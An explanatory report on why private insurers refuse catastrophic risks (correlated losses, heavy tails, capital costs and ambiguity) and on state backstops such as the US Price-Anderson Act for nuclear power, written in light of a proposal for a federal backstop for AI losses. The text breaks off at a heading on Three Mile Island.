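# Limits of Insurability and State Backstops for Catastrophic Technology Losses

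## How insurance carries large losses and when the state steps in

An insurer takes a payment in advance and agrees to bear a specified kind of loss if it happens. This arrangement suits most losses that households and businesses suffer, but not those from a reactor accident, a terrorist attack on a city centre or a pandemic. Such losses may be enormous, may affect many policyholders at once, and have little history from which to work out a price. Private insurers have at various times refused to cover them, limited the cover tightly, or sold it only with government backing.

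Artificial intelligence has made the subject pressing again. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 US insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies. It recommends that Congress prepare a backstop, an advance government commitment to pay losses above a set amount, modeled on the one the United States created for nuclear power in 1957. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of how the older arrangements work, and an imaginary fire can introduce most of the vocabulary.

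### A fire at a factory

Suppose a fire at a manufacturer's factory would cost $1 billion, of which $700 million is for rebuilding and re-equipping and $300 million is profit lost while the site is idle. If such a fire strikes any given factory once every 500 years on average, the expected loss is $2 million a year. That average is of little use to the owner, who loses either nothing or $1 billion in any year and would need close to $1 billion in reserve to be safe.

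If 1,000 such factories with different owners are pooled, and their fires are independent of one another, the pool should expect two fires a year. Six or more would occur in only about one year in sixty, so a fund of $5 billion, or $5 million per owner, would cover every claim in the other fifty-nine. An insurer can therefore protect its customers with smaller reserves than they would need separately, a general advantage that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes in *A framework for examining government-supported financial protection to respond to large-scale catastrophes* (2026). Each owner pays a premium, which has to cover the $2 million of expected loss, the insurer's expenses, and a return to the investors whose capital is held for bad years.

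All of this depends on the fires being independent. If a single cause could burn all 1,000 factories once in 500 years, each owner's expected loss would still be $2 million a year, but the pool would collect premiums for many years without paying claims and then owe $1 trillion at once. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one event produces claims on many policies. Adding more factories of the same kind makes this risk worse.

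A single insurer will rarely cover one site for $1 billion, even against an ordinary fire. According to the law firm Reed Smith, large buyers instead approach several markets and often end up with London, Bermuda and US insurers on the same risk. The result is a coverage tower, a stack of layers in which each payer covers losses above the limit of the layer below. The manufacturer's tower might look like this.

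| Part of the $1 billion loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | The manufacturer | $20 million |
| $20 million to $100 million | One primary insurer | $80 million |
| $100 million to $300 million | Four insurers | $200 million |
| $300 million to $800 million | Twenty insurers | $500 million |
| Above $800 million | The manufacturer again | $200 million |

The first $20 million is the retention, the part of a loss that the buyer bears before the next layer pays. Some large companies self-insure this part through a captive, an insurer they own. Each policy above the retention has a policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay under it, and the limits in this tower add up to $780 million. The manufacturer therefore bears $220 million, of which $20 million is the retention and $200 million is the loss above the top of the tower. It would also bear any additional loss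 from a worse fire.

The insurers pass on part of their shares through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Each of the twenty companies in the highest layer owes $25 million. If one of them has bought reinsurance for everything above $5 million on a single loss, its reinsurers pay $20 million. They may have passed some of that on to other reinsurers, or to investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Reinsurance spreads a local loss across the world's capital markets, but it does much less for a worldwide loss because the same reinsurers cover insurers in many towers.

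Whether the insurers pay depends on the cause of the fire. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named cause or kind of loss from a policy. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, distinguishes "named peril" policies, which cover only the causes they list, from "all-risk" policies, which cover whatever they do not expressly exclude. If every layer of an all-risk tower excludes war and a missile starts the fire, the manufacturer collects nothing. But if the wording does not mention a new cause of loss, the insurers may owe for a risk they never considered or charged for. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they tend to write an exclusion when they discover it.

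### Harm to other people

The insurance described so far is first-party cover, which pays for the buyer's own loss. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg distinguishes it from the other main kind, liability insurance (also called third-party cover), with the example of a fire that spreads to a neighbour's building. If the neighbour sues, claiming that the manufacturer's negligence caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability policy may cover the claim. The insurer usually has to hire and pay for the defence and to pay a settlement or judgment. Under some policies, defence costs count towards the limit, so $200,000 of legal costs under a $1 million policy would leave only $800,000 for the neighbour.

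Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally liable for a loss. Under the standard US general liability form, in the edition reproduced by the insurance agents' association Big I (2024), the insurer pays sums that the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages". If a fire spreads from the policyholder's property and ruins a neighbour who has no valid legal claim, the liability cover pays nothing towards the neighbour's loss.

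The legal rule can therefore matter as much as the size of the fire. Strict liability makes the manufacturer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a careful manufacturer may owe nothing even if its product burns down a whole street. A statute that limits damages also limits how much liability cover anyone needs to buy. A liability insurer has to estimate what courts would award, which for a catastrophe may differ greatly from what the victims lose.

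People once objected to liability insurance because it lets a wrongdoer pass the cost of harm to someone else. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), recounts that many Europeans in the early nineteenth century would have thought it immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. By 1990, liability insurers made more than 90% of all payments for civil wrongs in the United States.

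The old objection identified a real problem, which economists call moral hazard. A party has less reason to take care when someone else will pay for its losses. For example, a fully insured manufacturer gains little from installing sprinklers unless the insurer checks for them and lowers the premium.

Adverse selection arises earlier, when customers decide whether to buy. Those who know their risk is above average want the most cover, so an insurer that cannot tell them from other customers ends up with a riskier pool than it priced for.

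A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could order, so it has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. The accident costs that person no more than one that causes $30,000 of harm. Full liability insurance also looks like a poor bargain, since 70% of the premium would cover losses the buyer would never have had to bear. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a reactor capable of causing billions in losses. Damages from a large enough accident would exceed almost any company's assets, which is one reason legislatures sometimes require insurance.

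### Five responses to a loss too large for the market

Losses can be far larger than in the imaginary factory example. The OECD's *Examining the need for government-supported financial protection* puts the direct cost of Hurricane Katrina at $128 billion, Japan's 2011 earthquake at $211 billion, and COVID-19 at $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Insurers and governments have found five ways to handle potential losses larger than the market will cover, and they often combine them.

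Insurers can exclude a catastrophic risk from their policies. After COVID-19, they began making pandemic exclusions unambiguous across several lines of business, according to the broker Marsh McLennan. An exclusion protects the insurer's solvency and its ability to pay other claims, but it leaves the loss with whoever suffers it.

A legislature can impose a liability cap, a legal limit on what a company must pay those it harms. The company then faces a known maximum, which insurers may be willing to cover and investors to accept. Lawmakers sometimes add liability channelling, which directs all claims, or their cost, to one party, such as a reactor's operator, so that suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. Victims bear any losses above the cap unless someone else has agreed to pay.

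The companies that create a risk can pool it among themselves, for example through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, or through retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after an accident. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey by SWK on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how US reactor operators use both. A mutual covers damage to their own sites, and retrospective premiums supply the second layer of money for harm to the public. The arrangement gives each company some reason to care how the others behave, but the money has to come from an industry that has just had a disaster.

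The state can act as reinsurer. Private companies continue to sell policies and settle claims, and the government covers losses above a set amount. In the programmes that the OECD examines, policyholders pay premiums in advance and acquire a right to payment, while the government's power to borrow spreads an extreme loss over many years. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, studied 14 such programmes and found that many had stabilised markets or widened cover, but that their most important weakness was giving too little incentive to reduce risk. The association has an interest in how governments share this business, but this criticism does not obviously flatter insurers, whose participation is supposed to provide that incentive.

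Finally, a government can provide relief after the event through grants, loans, guarantees or tax deferrals. Taxpayers fund this relief, and recipients pay no premium. Ministers can direct the money to those in greatest need, but they can also change their minds, so a business cannot show a lender the prospect of relief as it can an insurance policy. If people expect a rescue anyway, they have an implicit backstop that is free to them and has no basis in law. The OECD warns that this expectation can discourage people from buying available insurance.

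The OECD favours insurance programmes for risks that recur fairly often and where certainty of payment matters, and relief for risks that are very rare and whose effects are hard to foresee. The kind of AI catastrophe that CSIS has in mind looks more like the second, yet CSIS recommends a standing backstop. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because the OECD's framework deals mainly with property damage from causes such as floods and earthquakes, which premiums and liability rules cannot make less likely, whereas a backstop for AI would also affect how the companies that build it behave.

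US law on commercial space launches combines several responses in one tower. According to SWK, a launch company must buy liability insurance up to the maximum probable loss calculated by the Federal Aviation Administration, capped at $500 million. The government may pay up to a further $1.5 billion above that, adjusted for inflation from 1988. The company is liable again for losses beyond the government's layer, as the manufacturer was at the top of its own tower, but by then it may well be judgment-proof.

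### The cases and the central question

The main cases appear here in order of date.

| Case | Date of response | Triggering event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 1957 | Insurers' unwillingness to cover commercial reactors in full | Liability cap and federal backstop; later an industry pool |
| US oil spills | 1990 | *Exxon Valdez* spill, 1989 | Liability cap, which the Deepwater Horizon spill tested in 2010 |
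| British terrorism | 1993 | IRA bombs in the City of London | Mutual reinsurer with a Treasury backstop |
| US terrorism | 2002 | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Federal reinsurance |
| AIG, a US insurer | 2008 | Collapse of the US mortgage market | Government rescue after the event |
| Pandemics | 2020 | COVID-19 | Exclusions, and relief after the event |
| State-backed cyberattacks | 2022 | NotPetya malware, 2017 | Exclusion across the Lloyd's of London market |

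In both the nuclear and terrorism cases, according to CSIS, private insurers would not carry the extreme losses alone and wrote the business only once government took the upper layer. The market's refusal to cover a technology does not necessarily show that the technology's harm has no practical bound. That inference has a precedent in the work of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, author of *Risk Society* (1986), who centred a theory of modern life on risks that nobody can calculate and that insurance therefore cannot cover, as Sørensen (2018) explains in *Ulrich Beck*.

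The size of a possible harm cannot fully explain why an insurer refuses to sell even a $25 million policy against it, because the policy limit caps what the insurer owes. The factory tower's insurers did not need to know how bad a fire could get, because none would owe more than its policy limit. Private insurers also have trouble covering some limited harms. Adverse selection makes unemployment hard to insure, and the law often forbids insurers to cover regulatory fines.

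## Why private insurers refuse some risks

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out its nine criteria in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). The Geneva Association sorts them into actuarial, market and societal groups.

| Group | Criterion | What makes a risk insurable |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of losses | Losses are independent of one another and predictable on average |
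| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay it |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Number of losses | Large enough to estimate a frequency |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | The insurer can control moral hazard and adverse selection |
| Market | Premium | It covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it |
| Market | Policy limits | Buyers find the available limits worth having |
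| Societal | Public policy | The cover is consistent with society's values |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

The criteria have no fixed thresholds. A maximum loss that would ruin a small insurer may be routine for a large reinsurer. Some risks, such as regulatory fines, may fail only one criterion, while others fail several. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) applied the criteria to cyber risk using 994 recorded losses and found that the main problems were interrelated losses, scarce data and severe information asymmetry. According to an industry assessment reported by CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria outright.

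Catastrophes tend to fail the insurability criteria of independence, maximum loss, average loss and number of losses. They then fail the premium criterion too, because each of these problems raises the price.

### Losses that arrive together

Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, described the apparent paradox that an insurer takes on its customers' uncertainty and must create stability from it. This is possible because independent losses partly cancel out. When losses are related, we can calculate how much of this effect remains.

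Take n policies of equal size. The loss on each has variance σ², a measure of how widely it spreads around its average. Any two losses have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the insurer's total loss is then:

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives a rough idea of how far a year's claims are likely to stray from the average. When ρ is zero, the standard deviation grows with the square root of n while expected claims grow with n, so claims in a bigger pool vary less relative to their expected total. With any positive ρ, enlarging the pool eventually stops helping, because the variance gains a term that grows with the square of n.

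Suppose each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |

If an insurer sells 10,000 independent policies with expected claims totaling $100 million, actual claims will fall within about 10% of that total in most years. If losses on any two policies instead have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of total claims is about as large as the expected total, and selling another 990,000 policies barely reduces that ratio.

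Even a correlation of 0.01 between claims can expose an insurer to a very large loss in a single year. Here, that correlation means that a claim on one policy raises the chance of a claim on any other from 1% to about 2%. It could result from an event that strikes once a century and produces claims on 10.9% of the policies, against 0.9% in every other year. The insurer would then pay about $90 million in an ordinary year and $1.09 billion in the year of the event. An underwriter with twenty ordinary years of accounts would see a steady and profitable line of business.

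Reinsurance does little to reduce this problem. If two insurers each hold 10,000 such policies, and the same correlation holds between one insurer's customers and the other's, the two insurers' total losses have a correlation of 0.99. A reinsurer that covers both therefore gets almost no diversification.

Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call these barely detectable links micro-correlations, and found them in claims on the US National Flood Insurance Program. The average correlation between randomly chosen pairs of counties was 0.04, and 91% of the pairs were statistically indistinguishable from unrelated ones, so an insurer that compared counties only in pairs would have seen little cause for concern. But the average correlation rose to 0.23 between the combined claims of two random groups of 100 counties, and to 0.71 for groups of 500.

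Tail dependence is the tendency of losses to be extreme at the same time, even if they are usually unrelated. In Florida, rivers can flood without high winds, and a windstorm may bring little flooding, but a severe hurricane brings both. Hurricane Katrina produced many claims in lines of business that other catastrophes had not hit heavily, including cargo, floating casinos, workers' compensation and life insurance. An ordinary correlation coefficient can miss tail dependence, since two pairs of risks may have the same correlation but very different chances of producing extreme losses together.

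Correlation between losses can raise the price of insurance above what customers will pay. Kousky and Cooke consider 10,000 homeowners who each face a 1% chance of losing $10,000, and an insurer that accepts no more than a 0.5% chance of running out of money. If the losses are independent, the insurer needs about $126 per policy, against an expected loss of $100. If the correlation is 0.1, it needs $911. They estimate that a risk-averse homeowner with $20,000 would pay up to about twice the expected loss per dollar of cover, and so would buy insurance at the first price but not the second.

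The $911 figure probably overstates the problem, because it is based on the insurer raising the whole fund from one year's premiums. If investors supplied the money at a cost of 8% a year, the same level of safety would require a premium of about $160. On the same assumptions about the homeowner, full cover is worth at most about $138, which is less than that premium, but there might still be a market for partial cover.

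### Losses with heavy tails

A single loss can also be hard to insure if its distribution has a heavy tail (or "fat tail"), meaning that the chance of exceeding a given size falls slowly as the size increases. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the average is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

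Consider accidents that cost at least $1 million and have an exponent of 1. One in a thousand costs more than $1 billion, and one in a million costs more than $1 trillion. If a policy has a limit L, the insurer's expected payment per accident is:

$1 million × (1 + ln(L / $1 million))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The expected payment is about $7.9 million with a limit of $1 billion and $14.8 million with a limit of $1 trillion. Each further thousandfold increase in the limit adds another $6.9 million. A policy without a limit therefore has an infinite expected cost, so no premium could cover it.

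Raising the policy limit from $1 billion to $1 trillion less than doubles these average payments, but the standard deviation of the payment rises from about $44 million to about $1.4 billion. The insurer must also have enough capital to pay the full limit in the worst case, which may be unaffordable even though the limit keeps the expected payment finite.

Pooling does not help in the usual way either. The most likely way for the average cost of 100 such accidents to exceed $1 billion is for one of them to cost more than $100 billion. Each accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing that much, which makes the chance that at least one of the 100 does about 1 in 1,000, the same as the chance that a single accident costs more than $1 billion.

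Kousky and Cooke tested whether real perils behave this way by adding together the losses of randomly chosen counties. Groups of ten thinned the tail of US crop losses, but flood claims, adjusted for local income, kept much the same tail even in groups of 50. The heaviness of the tail also depends on the unit of measurement. Deaths from US natural disasters have a very heavy tail when counted by county, but not when divided by the county's population, because the worst totals came from disasters that struck populous places.

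Actual losses are finite because there is a limited amount to destroy. However, Ibragimov and Walden (2007) argue in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that an unbounded distribution may still be a reasonable approximation when the largest possible losses are big compared with the number of risks available to pool.

Heavy tails might also explain why insurers avoid a risk that they could afford to share. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model an industry with enough capacity to spread catastrophe risk fully through reinsurance, where each insurer may still choose to stay out. With heavy enough tails, an insurer that holds shares of two catastrophe risks can be in more danger than one that holds all of a single risk. Diversification helps only once many insurers have joined the pool, so no insurer gains by joining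 first. The trap requires limited liability, which means that an insurer's owners can lose no more than they put in. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could coordinate insurers' entry into the pool. Their result shows that such a trap is possible, but not that any particular market is in one.

### The cost of capital kept ready

Even a loss with a known probability and a fixed maximum can be too expensive to insure. Suppose a company wants to insure a $10 billion layer that an accident will use up once in 250 years on average. The expected loss is $40 million a year. But the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in any year, and the investors who put up that money want a return for risking it. If they require 8% a year, that adds $800 million. The annual premium then has to be at least $840 million, or 21 times the expected loss.

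The premium becomes a larger multiple of the expected loss as the event gets rarer, because the expected loss shrinks while the insurer must still hold the same capital. At the same 8% cost of capital, a layer that pays out once in 25 years costs 3 times its expected loss, and one that pays out once in 1,000 years costs 81 times its expected loss.

An insurer can reduce the cost by holding the same capital against several risks. If a reinsurer covers ten of these layers against unrelated events, two or more will pay out in the same year only about once in 1,400 years. If it holds $10 billion against all ten, the capital charge falls to $80 million per layer and the premium to $120 million. Sharing capital this way is much harder for a peril that is far larger than anything else the reinsurer covers, or that would strike all ten layers together.

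Actual prices have also been high, though usually less than 21 times the expected loss. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, examined cover that the US insurer USAA bought in 1997 for the part of its losses from a single hurricane that fell between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. Investors in a catastrophe bond put $400 million at risk and received 5.76% a year above a benchmark interest rate. The modelling firm estimated the expected loss at 0.63%, so the investors received 9.1 times the expected loss. In 1996 California's state earthquake fund agreed to pay a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway 6.3 times the expected loss. Froot also found that insurers commonly did not reinsure their largest losses, although theory predicts that these are the losses they should most want to reinsure.

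Some of this was probably profit. Investors wanted about three times as many USAA notes as were for sale, and Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million relative to the stock market after the California announcement. Froot considers imperfections in capital markets, combined with reinsurers' market power, the most important explanation. In *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell used US catastrophe reinsurance data from 1970 to 1994 and concluded that market power could not be the whole explanation. Reinsurers' high cost of capital also appeared to matter a good deal.

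Jaffee and Russell (1996), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, thought that private catastrophe insurance had failed in the United States mainly because capital was difficult to arrange. High prices ought to attract more capital, but insurers collect premiums evenly over time and must pay catastrophe losses all at once. An insurer that charged $40 million a year for the layer above would need 250 years to save $10 billion, and the accident might happen in the first year.

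Insurers also faced institutional obstacles to saving for catastrophes. Accounting rules did not let them set up reserves against disasters that had not yet happened, and the tax system did not encourage saving for them. Managers feared that large idle cash holdings would attract a hostile takeover. Regulators were reluctant to approve higher rates for a company that already looked rich. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, 93% of insurers in California either left the homeowners' market or strictly limited what they would sell, according to *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, Reimer's synopsis of the version Jaffee and Russell published in 1997.

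If these obstacles explain the refusals, changing the rules might bring insurers back. Jaffee and Russell thought private companies would probably return if they had the same advantages as state schemes. They argued this more forcefully in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?* (2005), noting that a once-in-a-century flood costing $50 billion was well within the roughly $400 billion that US property and casualty insurers could carry. Insurers had at various times sold flood, earthquake, hurricane and terrorism cover, often cheaply, and had then withdrawn suddenly after a disaster. Jaffee and Russell saw these withdrawals as something of a panic, and suspected that managers wanted to show Wall Street smooth earnings.

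The $400 billion overstates the capital available for this one risk, because the same money backed every other policy the industry had sold. Still, the disaster had not made another one more likely, and capital costs alone do not easily explain why insurers first sold the cover cheaply and then stopped selling it. It seems more likely that they had not known what the risk was.

### Risks with no record

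The calculations so far assume that the insurer knows the probabilities. Economists call not knowing them ambiguity, and the extra amount an insurer charges because of it is an ambiguity loading.

An insurer that simply averages the possible probabilities will underestimate its risk, because any mistake about the probability applies to every policy at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 policies with $1 million at stake on each, suppose that accidents are independent and that the insurer thinks the annual chance of a claim is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the standard deviation is about $51 million, five times what it would be if the insurer knew that the chance was 1%. To hold its risk of running short at 0.5%, the insurer needs about $178 million instead of $126 million. If it cautiously prices at the higher rate, it collects $150 million,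 which is an ambiguity loading of 50%.

Kousky and Cooke describe a standard model in which losses are independent and thin-tailed for anyone who knows their scale. For anyone who does not, the same losses are correlated and Pareto-distributed, so ignorance alone can produce correlation and heavy tails.

Competition gives an underwriter another reason to add a loading. When several insurers bid for a risk that none of them understands, the lowest bidder wins and is also the most likely to have underestimated the risk.

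When losses are frequent, the ambiguity soon fades, because a single year would show whether the 10,000 policies produce about 50 claims or about 150. An insurer learns much more slowly about rare events. The chance of going twenty years without a disaster is 92% if one strikes every 250 years on average, and 67% if one strikes every 50. Such a record therefore does little to distinguish the two rates, even though the expected loss differs fivefold.

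Estimates can change considerably even for hurricanes, which have a long record. Froot reports that the expected loss on USAA's cover fell from 0.63% to 0.44% between 1997 and 1999, mainly because the modelling firm had revised its model. The property USAA insured had, if anything, become more exposed. Some risks may have no frequency to estimate. *Catastrophe Futures Financial Markets for Unknown Risks* (1999) gives the examples of global warming and ozone depletion, whose causes are hard to imagine repeating, and proposes hedging such risks through securities markets as well as conventional insurance.

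An insurer can add a loading to the premium, and customers may accept it. The insurer is likely to refuse the risk when the range of plausible probabilities is so wide that a premium safe for the insurer would seem unreasonably high to buyers.

### Four reasons for refusal

The word "uninsurable" covers four different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One reason private insurers refuse a risk is that its losses are too correlated, so a limit on each policy does little to contain the insurer's total loss. The insurer can sell fewer policies, limit its total payment for any one event, or look for reinsurers whose other risks are unrelated, if there are any.

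A risk may instead go uninsured because holding capital against it costs too much. Even if everyone agrees on the probability and size of a loss to the $10 billion layer, the customer may be unwilling to pay 21 times the expected loss. Cheaper capital helps, and so might the tax and accounting changes that Jaffee and Russell wanted. A government can avoid the cost of idle capital by borrowing after the event, but taxpayers then carry a risk that private investors would have demanded payment to bear.

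More capital helps little when a risk is too uncertain to price, because investors cannot tell what return to ask for. Records of accidents and near misses help more, as does time. Retrospective premiums avoid part of the problem because nobody has to price the accident in advance.

The remaining possibility is that the harm has no upper bound, or one too high to matter in practice. No one can reliably promise to pay the whole of such a loss, but this does not by itself explain why an insurer declines a policy with a low limit.

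## Nuclear power and the capped liability of the Price-Anderson Act

By 1957, US insurers had formed pools that would provide nuclear operators with $60 million of liability cover, a low limit that capped the insurers' own losses. Utilities and reactor makers would have had to bear any damage above that amount themselves, and they were reluctant to build commercial reactors on those terms.

*Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), published by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1957, estimated how large that damage could be. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and calculated the effects of the worst possible accident. A sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage if the emergency cooling and the containment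 also failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds a figure of 43,000 injuries. The insurers' $60 million would have paid for less than 1% of the $7 billion, which is roughly $80 billion in 2025 prices.

The AEC polled experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident. They put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". At one in a million, the expected property damage is $7,000 a year, a trivial cost for a power station. If the true probability was a thousand times higher, the expected damage is $7 million a year. Reactors had almost no operating record to show which figure was closer. An update in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion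 of damage, because reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material. The AEC kept the update from the public for years.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It required operators to buy the $60 million of private cover, committed the federal government to pay the next $500 million, and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. The victims of the worst accident in WASH-740 would have received about eight cents for each dollar of lost property. The government charged $30 a year per megawatt of heat for its cover, or $15,000 for a reactor of the size in that study. That fee covers the expected cost only if accidents that use up the full $500 million happen less than once in 33,000 years of a reactor's operation. It was more than enough if the experts' guess at the accident rate was right, but a large subsidy if the rate was a thousand times higher.

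### From a federal indemnity to an industry pool

Congress originally intended the scheme to last ten years, by which time insurers were expected to understand the risk better. It has since extended the Act five times, and in 1975 it changed who pays. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a draft report to Congress prepared for the AEC's regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the mechanism. Each owner of a large reactor promised to pay a retrospective premium if an accident at any large reactor in the country exhausted the private cover. As this industry money grew, the federal indemnity shrank by the same amount.

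The premium was at first no more than $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, so the pool could raise $400 million. With $160 million of private cover, that reached the original $560 million cap, and the federal layer for large operating reactors ended. The cap has since risen with the size of the pool.

CSIS modeled its AI proposal on the 1957 arrangement, which was a full government backstop. Today's arrangement for large reactors is mostly a pool in which competitors share the risk. The federal government shifted its share of the risk to the industry over seven years. This was possible because dozens of companies soon had valuable plants and steady revenue, whereas a pool of this kind would have had almost no members in 1957.

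The older scheme still applies to small reactors and Department of Energy contractors. Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical capacity do not join the industry pool, and their liability limit is still $560 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors. One private policy of no more than $74 million would cover all six, and the government would pay any remaining damages up to the limit. The government also indemnifies the contractors who run the department's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident.

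An environmental group and people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court before the industry pool had replaced the federal money. They argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process. A federal district judge agreed, reasoning that $560 million bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that the limit encouraged carelessness, and that it made a few victims pay for a benefit the whole country enjoyed.

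In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It treated the Act as ordinary economic regulation, for which Congress needs only a rational purpose, and accepted that encouraging private nuclear power was one. In exchange for their right to unlimited damages, victims received a guaranteed fund and, after a serious release, would not have to prove fault. Without the Act, they might have won a larger judgment but been unable to collect it from a bankrupt utility. The Court cited the licensing rules and the owner's risk of losing its own plant as safeguards against carelessness.

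The Court also relied on a statement Congress added to the Act in 1975, which said it would take whatever action it thought necessary to protect the public from a disaster exceeding the cap. This is weak support because one Congress cannot oblige a later one to spend money. The justices thought that the chance of an accident with losses above the cap was remote and that Congress would probably respond as it had to other disasters.

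The most recent extension, in 2024, allows the NRC to bring newly licensed reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate, even if the law expires.

### The layers today

If an accident at one large reactor caused $10 billion of harm to the public, American Nuclear Insurers would cover the first $500 million. This pool of US insurance companies writes all the liability cover for reactor sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the policy limit. The participating insurers can charge such a low rate because the same capital also backs their cover for fires, storms and lawsuits unrelated to reactors.

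The remaining $9.5 billion is divided equally among the 95 reactors in the industry pool, at $100 million each. The law limits the owners' annual payment to $24.7 million per reactor, so they would pay their share in five annual instalments, and the pool could collect at most $2.3 billion in any year. Once payments exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for which claims are paid first.

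A still larger accident could use up each reactor's full retrospective premium of $158 million and a 5% surcharge, for a total of $165.9 million. Some recent papers put the maximum at about $13 billion rather than $16 billion because the figures date from different years. The Congressional Research Service (2018) gave the older figures.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private cover per site | $450 million | $500 million |
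| Retrospective premium per reactor | $121.3 million | $158.0 million |
| The same with the 5% surcharge | $127.4 million | $165.9 million |
| Reactors in the pool | 102 | 95 |
| Maximum for one accident | $13.4 billion | $16.3 billion |

The total was $13.4 billion in October 2020, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The NRC raised the retrospective premium for inflation in 2023, as the law requires every five years, and the private layer rose in January 2024. These changes brought the total to its current $16.3 billion, or $15.5 billion without the surcharge. Because the cap depends on the number of reactors, it would fall by about $1.7 billion if ten of them left the pool and nothing else changed.

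Because owners pay only after an accident, they don't have to keep $15 billion available. At 8% a year, doing so would cost $1.2 billion annually, or nearly $13 million per reactor. But owners might have to pay while their reactors are shut down and earning nothing. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down all its reactors for long periods, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. If US regulators did the same, owners would owe up to $24.7 million a year for each idle reactor.

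### What victims have to prove

Under the Act, the reactor operator's insurance and the industry pool pay for an accident on behalf of whoever is liable. A victim may still sue the maker of a faulty valve, whereas in Japan and most other countries with nuclear liability laws, the victim can sue only the operator. Under both arrangements, the valve maker pays little for the harm its valve causes.

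Operators must also give up most of their legal defences, but only after a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They can no longer argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. They also lose some of the protection of time limits on lawsuits, which matters for cancers that appear decades later. A claimant still has to prove that radiation from the accident caused the illness, which is often the hardest part of the case.

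All US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, on the grounds that Price-Anderson covers them. A homeowner near a reactor therefore cannot buy private cover to supplement the public scheme, and would depend entirely on Congress for any loss the pool could not pay.

Congress has mainly promised a procedure for handling claims above the cap. Amendments in 1988 set a goal of "full and prompt compensation" and require the president to send Congress a compensation plan if a court finds that claims may exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specify where the extra money would come from. Congress could use taxes, charge the nuclear industry more, or fail to agree on anything. For large reactors, the arrangement is closer to an implicit backstop than to a government commitment to pay.

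The damage from an accident could greatly exceed the cap. In its 2025 paper, the service cites media reports that put the damage to the public from Fukushima above $90 billion, and calculates that liability for a similar US accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. That figure treats the releases as three separate incidents, each with its own round of retrospective premiums. If a court decided that they were one incident, the cap would be $16.3 billion.

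### Three Mile Island

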